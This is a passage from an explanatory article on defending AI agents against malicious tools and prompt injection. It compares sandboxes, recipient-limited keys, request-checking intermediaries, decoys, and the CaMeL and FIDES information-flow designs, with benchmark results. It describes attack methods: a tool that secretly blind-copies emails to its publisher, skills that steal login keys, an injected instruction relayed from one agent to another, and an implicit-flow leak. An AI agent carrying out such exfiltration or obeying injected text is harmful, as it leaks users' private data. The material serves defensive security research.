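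Some services already issue narrow keys for other purposes. OpenAI, for example, has a key that can only connect a computing environment to its agent service. A program that steals this key can't use it to read the owner's data. A recipient limit applies the same principle to email, but users can adopt it only if their email service offers it.

The check runs on the service's computers, where the tool can't interfere with it. It would also work for a remote MCP server, whose code runs on computers the user doesn't control. But the operator of a remote server would still see every message the agent gave the server, and could copy the text without sending an email.

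Recipient lists suit an agent that sends reports to the same ten colleagues, but they are a nuisance for one that answers new customers. If 20 of its 200 daily messages go to new people, someone has to approve 20 addresses a day. Each request is easy to understand, and 20 prompts are far better than 200, but that may still be too many.

An attacker could also avoid the user's key by including a key to the publisher's Postmark account in the tool and using it to send a second message. The network allowlist would permit the connection, and the recipient limit on the user's key would not apply. postmark-mcp did not do this, so a recipient limit would have stopped the version that people installed.

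### An intermediary that compares the request with the call

A trusted program between the tool and the internet could stop both versions of the attack. The user or employer would run it outside the tool's sandbox and make it the tool's only connection to the outside. For Dana's invoice, it would work like this:

1. The agent calls the email tool with Dana's address, a subject and a message. The agent's software also gives the intermediary a copy of the call.
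2. The tool prepares its request to the email service. It has only a placeholder, because the intermediary holds the real key.
3. The intermediary reads the request and compares the recipients with those in the agent's call.
4. If they match, it inserts the real key and forwards the request. If it finds an extra address or a different key, it blocks the request.

Claude Code already has part of this. In its "mask" mode, sandboxed commands receive a placeholder instead of a credential, and a proxy (a program that relays connections) inserts the real value for approved hosts. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, a feature Anthropic still describes as experimental. The proxy doesn't compare the request with the agent's call, and the mode covers shell commands but not MCP servers. A script would be unable to read the credential but could still misuse it at an approved host.

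Comparing requests is hard because legitimate tools change what the agent gives them. An email tool might add a default sender, convert plain text into a formatted message or download an attachment. If the intermediary required an exact match, it would block all of these. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* found that strict permissions can likewise prevent legitimate variation in a call.

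For email, the intermediary could require the recipients to match exactly but allow more variation in formatting. Even if the tool added private data to the message, the data would go only to Dana. The intermediary would also have to block requests that match no call, such as one that sets up automatic notifications to a stranger.

Someone has to write these rules for every service and update them when the service changes. An intermediary that can read and check every request from a simple email tool is almost an email tool itself, so a company might find it easier to write its own email tool. An intermediary makes more sense if many outside tools use the same service.

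It also relies on the agent's call being right. If hostile text leads the agent to email a stranger, the request will match the call and go through. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES address this by controlling which data may go to whom.

### Decoys and email logs

Some controls reveal a theft only after it has happened. One is a decoy record, a made-up customer, email address or key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The user could include a decoy address in a message sent through the email tool. If a stranger later writes to that address, someone has probably copied the message. A different decoy for each tool would help identify the source of a leak.

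A decoy raises an alarm only if an attacker uses it. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have read thousands of messages, or sold them to a patient buyer, without contacting a decoy address, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a tool is safe.

The email service's log is more reliable for this attack because it records blind copies. A simple program could compare the log with the agent's calls and disable the key when it finds an unexpected recipient. The intermediary makes the same comparison, but the program wouldn't have to decrypt traffic or risk blocking a legitimate message.

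The time between log checks determines how many emails leak. If the agent sends 200 emails a day, a daily check would limit the loss to about 200, and an hourly check would limit it to about eight if the emails were sent evenly through the day. The first email would leak however often the log was checked, and it might contain a password. The log would also miss copies sent from the publisher's own account.

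The table compares the controls on the blind copy and on a skill whose script posts login keys to an unfamiliar web address.

| Control | Hidden blind copy | Script that steals login keys |
|---|---|---|
| File sandbox | Lets it through | Stops it if the key folder is closed |
| Network allowlist | Lets it through | Stops it if the address is not on the list |
| Key limited to approved recipients | Stops it, unless the tool brings its own key | No effect |
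| Intermediary that compares requests | Stops it | Stops it if the script has no other connection |
| Decoy | May reveal it later | May reveal it when the thief tries a decoy key |
| Email service's log | Reveals it later | No effect |

An ordinary sandbox therefore defends well against the most common kind of malicious skill, which has to reach data or addresses that its task doesn't need. The blind copy is harder to stop because it uses only the access that an email tool must have.

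### Setup work and broken tools

Sandboxes also break legitimate software. Anthropic lists many programs that fail in Claude Code's sandbox or need special settings. Docker doesn't work inside it. Most database programs can't connect even to an approved host, because they don't use the sandbox's proxy. On Macs, the command-line tools for GitHub and Google's cloud may fail, and git fails when it connects through SSH, a common method of secure login.

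The usual fix is to run the program outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. Excluding every Docker command from the sandbox exempts everything Docker can do. Excluding a script in the project folder can be worse, because the agent can rewrite the script and then run it without restrictions.

Claude Code may also offer to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, this normally produces a prompt, but an existing allow-rule for the command approves the retry too. If a developer has a rule that allows all Python programs, a script that fails inside the sandbox could therefore run again outside it without a prompt. Many of the broad rules that Anthropic counted in June 2026 were of this kind. Users can turn off these retries, but then have to deal with each failure themselves.

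Employers can use Claude Code's managed settings to centrally require the sandbox, forbid retries outside it and fix the list of permitted domains. They can also prevent Claude Code from starting when the sandbox is unavailable. Otherwise, it runs commands without the sandbox if a necessary component is missing. This setting also prevents Claude Code from starting on ordinary Windows, where the sandbox doesn't run, so developers there have to use a Linux environment or a container.

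## CaMeL and FIDES: controlling which data may go to whom

A sandbox limits which addresses a tool can contact, but not what data it sends there. With information-flow control, software records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, then uses those records to decide whether the agent may send it to a particular recipient. Computer scientists worked out the theory in the 1970s, and two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, apply it to AI agents. Both are meant to stop indirect prompt injection, in which hostile text in an email or web page redirects the agent.

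### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request much like the following one. Maya asks her agent to send Dana the March invoice, and adds that Dana's address is in the last email Maya received. CaMeL would handle this in five steps:

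1. A planning model reads Maya's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program fetches the email, extracts the address, fetches the invoice and sends it. The planning model never sees the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
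4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email.
5. Before the invoice goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the last ten invoices to a stranger. The planning model has already written a program without that step, and the second model can't call tools. But the hostile text might still trick the second model into returning the stranger's address instead of Dana's. CaMeL's developers pointed out this weakness in the two-model arrangement, which Willison had proposed in 2023. They address it by tracking where values come from. Because the address came from an email, a policy can require Maya's approval unless she already trusts that address.

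*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tag on each value, one for its sources and one for its permitted readers. The policy receives the call, its contents and these tags, and returns a decision with a reason.

### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind, so a summary of a trusted report and an untrusted email is untrusted.

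CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program in advance, whereas FIDES's planning model chooses one step at a time. FIDES protects its planning model from hostile text by replacing untrusted results with placeholders. The model can pass a placeholder to a tool without seeing the hidden text, or have a second model, which has no tools, answer a question about that text.

For example, Maya might ask the agent to create a calendar entry if any of her last three emails requests a meeting. The planning model needs only a yes or no, so FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to those two options. Hostile text in an email could make the answer wrong, but a single "yes" can't carry instructions. The planning model can also read the full text, but FIDES then treats its later decisions as untrusted.

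FIDES checks these labels against two basic rules before each tool call. An action with serious consequences can run only if trusted data led to it, and the agent can send data only if every recipient may read it. Developers choose which rules apply to each tool.

### Two documents and three people

The second rule needs only a little set theory. Write R(x) for the set of people who may read item x. If the agent makes a new item z from x and y, then

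R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y),

where ∩ means the people who appear in both sets. If S is the set of recipients, the agent may send z only if S ⊆ R(z), which means that everyone in S is also in R(z).

Say that Maya's agent has read two documents. The March invoice has the readers {Maya, Dana}. The delivery schedule has the readers {Maya, Dana, Luis}, because Luis drives the van. Maya asks for a message that covers both the bill and the delivery date. Its permitted readers are

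{Maya, Dana} ∩ {Maya, Dana, Luis} = {Maya, Dana}.

| Recipients | Is everyone in {Maya, Dana}? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Sent |
| Luis | No | Blocked, or Maya decides |
| Dana and Luis | No | Blocked, or Maya decides |

The rule can be too strict. Suppose the agent has read both documents and writes Luis a message that mentions only the delivery date. Luis is allowed to read the schedule, but the software can't tell which document influenced the model's words, so it assumes both did and stops the message. Placeholders reduce this problem because a document the planning model hasn't read doesn't affect the label on what the model writes.

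The same rule can catch honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who wants to know the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send the reply to Marco without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could have replied to him without asking Alex.

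### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested both designs on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that no attacks succeeded against CaMeL with GPT-4o. Without any attacks, CaMeL completed 53.6% of the tasks, compared with 83.0% for an undefended agent. The comparison is rough because the researchers couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used the published ones. CaMeL also needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge.

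Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with the same model and an attacker who knew which tools the agent had. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and none with them on. The next table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
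|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES regains some of the performance lost to the policy checks, except in travel, where the rules already allowed most actions and GPT-4o often used the placeholders badly. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 used them better and raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted.

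The perfect security scores depend on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could come from a field they had wrongly trusted. AgentDojo may also be too easy. Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped every attack in their own AgentDojo test by having a model clean each tool result before the agent read it, and their agent still completed 74.1% of the tasks. A better argument for CaMeL and FIDES than their scores is that their checks don't depend on a model recognising an attack, so clever wording doesn't help an attack get past a correct rule.

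### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such changes. For example, a shop's checkout page might require the agent to log in first, or a site might email a one-time code. CaMeL completed none of the 60 with any of the four models in the main comparison, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. Li and colleagues did not test FIDES. It can change its plan, but after revealing untrusted text it would often need approval for the next important step.

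A planning model can prepare for surprises by writing many branches into its program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also exploit the branches. If the program includes a step for closing cookie notices, a fake notice in an advertisement can get the agent to click through to the attacker's website.

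### Gaps between agents and inside programs

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. In the applicant database, they hid an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent didn't act on the instruction, but it pasted the summary containing it into a request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words and sent the email.

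The researchers' remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately. On their own benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the remedy. The remedy reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a subtler leak in CaMeL's tracking. A program might start with "rich" set to true and change it to false only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that line, so the interpreter never marks the value as secret. The program can then send an email if "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high. An attacker would have trouble using this, because the planning model writes the program before it sees any hostile text. But CaMeL's tracking still doesn't cover every way data can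 influence a message. FIDES deliberately leaves a similar gap, since closing it would block too many useful actions.

Garby and colleagues also report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. Neither Peters-Gill and colleagues nor Foerster and colleagues used such policies in their tests. Their results therefore show how well an agent works when strangers can't change its plan, but not when software also controls who receives the data.

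### The assumption that tools are honest

CaMeL and FIDES would both have let postmark-mcp copy Maya's invoice. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that both designs trust the tools and leave hostile tool descriptions out of scope.

In the earlier example, the message about the invoice and the delivery has the readers {Maya, Dana}. The agent calls the email tool with Dana as the only recipient. Since {Dana} ⊆ {Maya, Dana}, the check allows the call. The tool then adds the publisher's address, and neither system checks the message again.

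A malicious tool could also provide false labels. In Microsoft's prototypes, an MCP server can label its results and publish the policies for its own tools, so a hostile server could mark its text as trusted or publish a policy that allows everything. Even a server that provides no labels can benefit, because the experimental version of FIDES introduced in Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) treats results from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should treat them as untrusted instead, which would be much safer for tools written by strangers.

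Information-flow control can still limit what a malicious tool receives. Suppose a weather tool's author writes a description that asks for the user's recent emails. A policy can treat the author as a recipient, and the call fails because the author isn't permitted to read those emails. This would also work for a remote server, whose outgoing requests the user can't inspect. It wouldn't work for an outside email tool, which needs the message to work.

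### Checking the request that leaves the tool

The same sets can stop the blind copy if software checks the tool's final request against them. The intermediary described earlier could do this, because it reads everything an email tool sends. The request from postmark-mcp lists Dana and the publisher as recipients. The publisher is not in {Maya, Dana}, so the intermediary would block the request.

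To do so, the intermediary has to determine which label applies. The tool receives ordinary text and could reword or disguise it, so the label can't stay attached to the text. The intermediary would have to treat anything leaving the tool as if it might contain everything the tool has ever received. Suppose the tool first handles the message for Dana, whose allowed readers are {Maya, Dana}, and then one for Luis, whose allowed readers are {Maya, Luis}. The intersection is {Maya}, so the intermediary would block the legitimate message to Luis.

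Starting a fresh copy of the tool for each call would solve this, provided the copy kept nothing from earlier calls, because only the current message's label would then matter. Judging by AgentBound's startup times, few people would notice the delay.

If the intermediary also makes an exception for calls based on trusted instructions, the exception should cover only the recipients in the agent's own call. Microsoft's sample policy for channel messages allows any such call, whoever is in the channel, because users sometimes want to share a document with someone new. Maya's request to email Dana was trusted too, so applying the same exception to everything the tool then sent would let the copy to the publisher through.

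Checking readers and comparing the request with the agent's call catch different problems, so an intermediary should do both.

| Outgoing message | Comparison with the agent's call | Check of permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The tool adds its publisher as a hidden recipient | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Hostile text leads the agent to email the invoice to a stranger | Lets it through | Blocks it |
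| The tool secretly copies Dana on a message to Maya that Dana may read | Blocks it | Lets it through |

### Who writes the labels and policies

Some labels are easy to create because other software already has the information. Costa and colleagues took an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. GitHub's MCP server can now label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. With these labels, an agent that has read both a stranger's public comment and private code can't post publicly without approval. The labels are only approximate, because someone may have forwarded the email to other people, or a colleague may have pasted hostile text into a private repository.

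Other tools need more work. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to MCP servers that lack them. For each tool, someone has to specify the format of its results, write a function that assigns labels, and write or choose a policy. An employer could do this once for a small set of approved tools. An individual who installs a new server every week probably won't do this work, and shouldn't leave it to the server's author.

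CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain its policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says this makes him nervous because he still finds Amazon's cloud permissions confusing.

Some rules are also hard to write as a check on a single call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before finishing. CaMeL can refuse a particular call, but its policies have no natural way to require a later one. It may also fail to detect that a plan lacks a necessary approval until the last step, after all the earlier steps have run. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before it runs and returns any faults to the planning model for repair.

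### How often users must approve exceptions

When a call breaks a rule, the system can block it or ask the user to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals different agents running OpenAI's o3-mini model would need on AgentDojo. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model information about the rules so it can avoid breaking them.

| Agent | Approvals across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
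|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a call breaks a rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

If these rates held for an agent that did 200 such tasks a day, FIDES would require about 39 approvals instead of 99. That would be an improvement, but 39 prompts a day may still cause fatigue. The count also depends on the model. With o4-mini, FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and Prudentia needed 19.2.

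Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve the right calls and stop the wrong ones. Labels should make those decisions easier, because the prompt can show who would gain access. For example, "Luis can't currently read this invoice" is a much clearer warning than a request to run the email tool.

Prudentia can also ask the user to declare a piece of text trustworthy. If a colleague emails Maya a list of ten jobs, she can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if she overlooks a hostile instruction in the list, her approval removes the protection from every action that follows.
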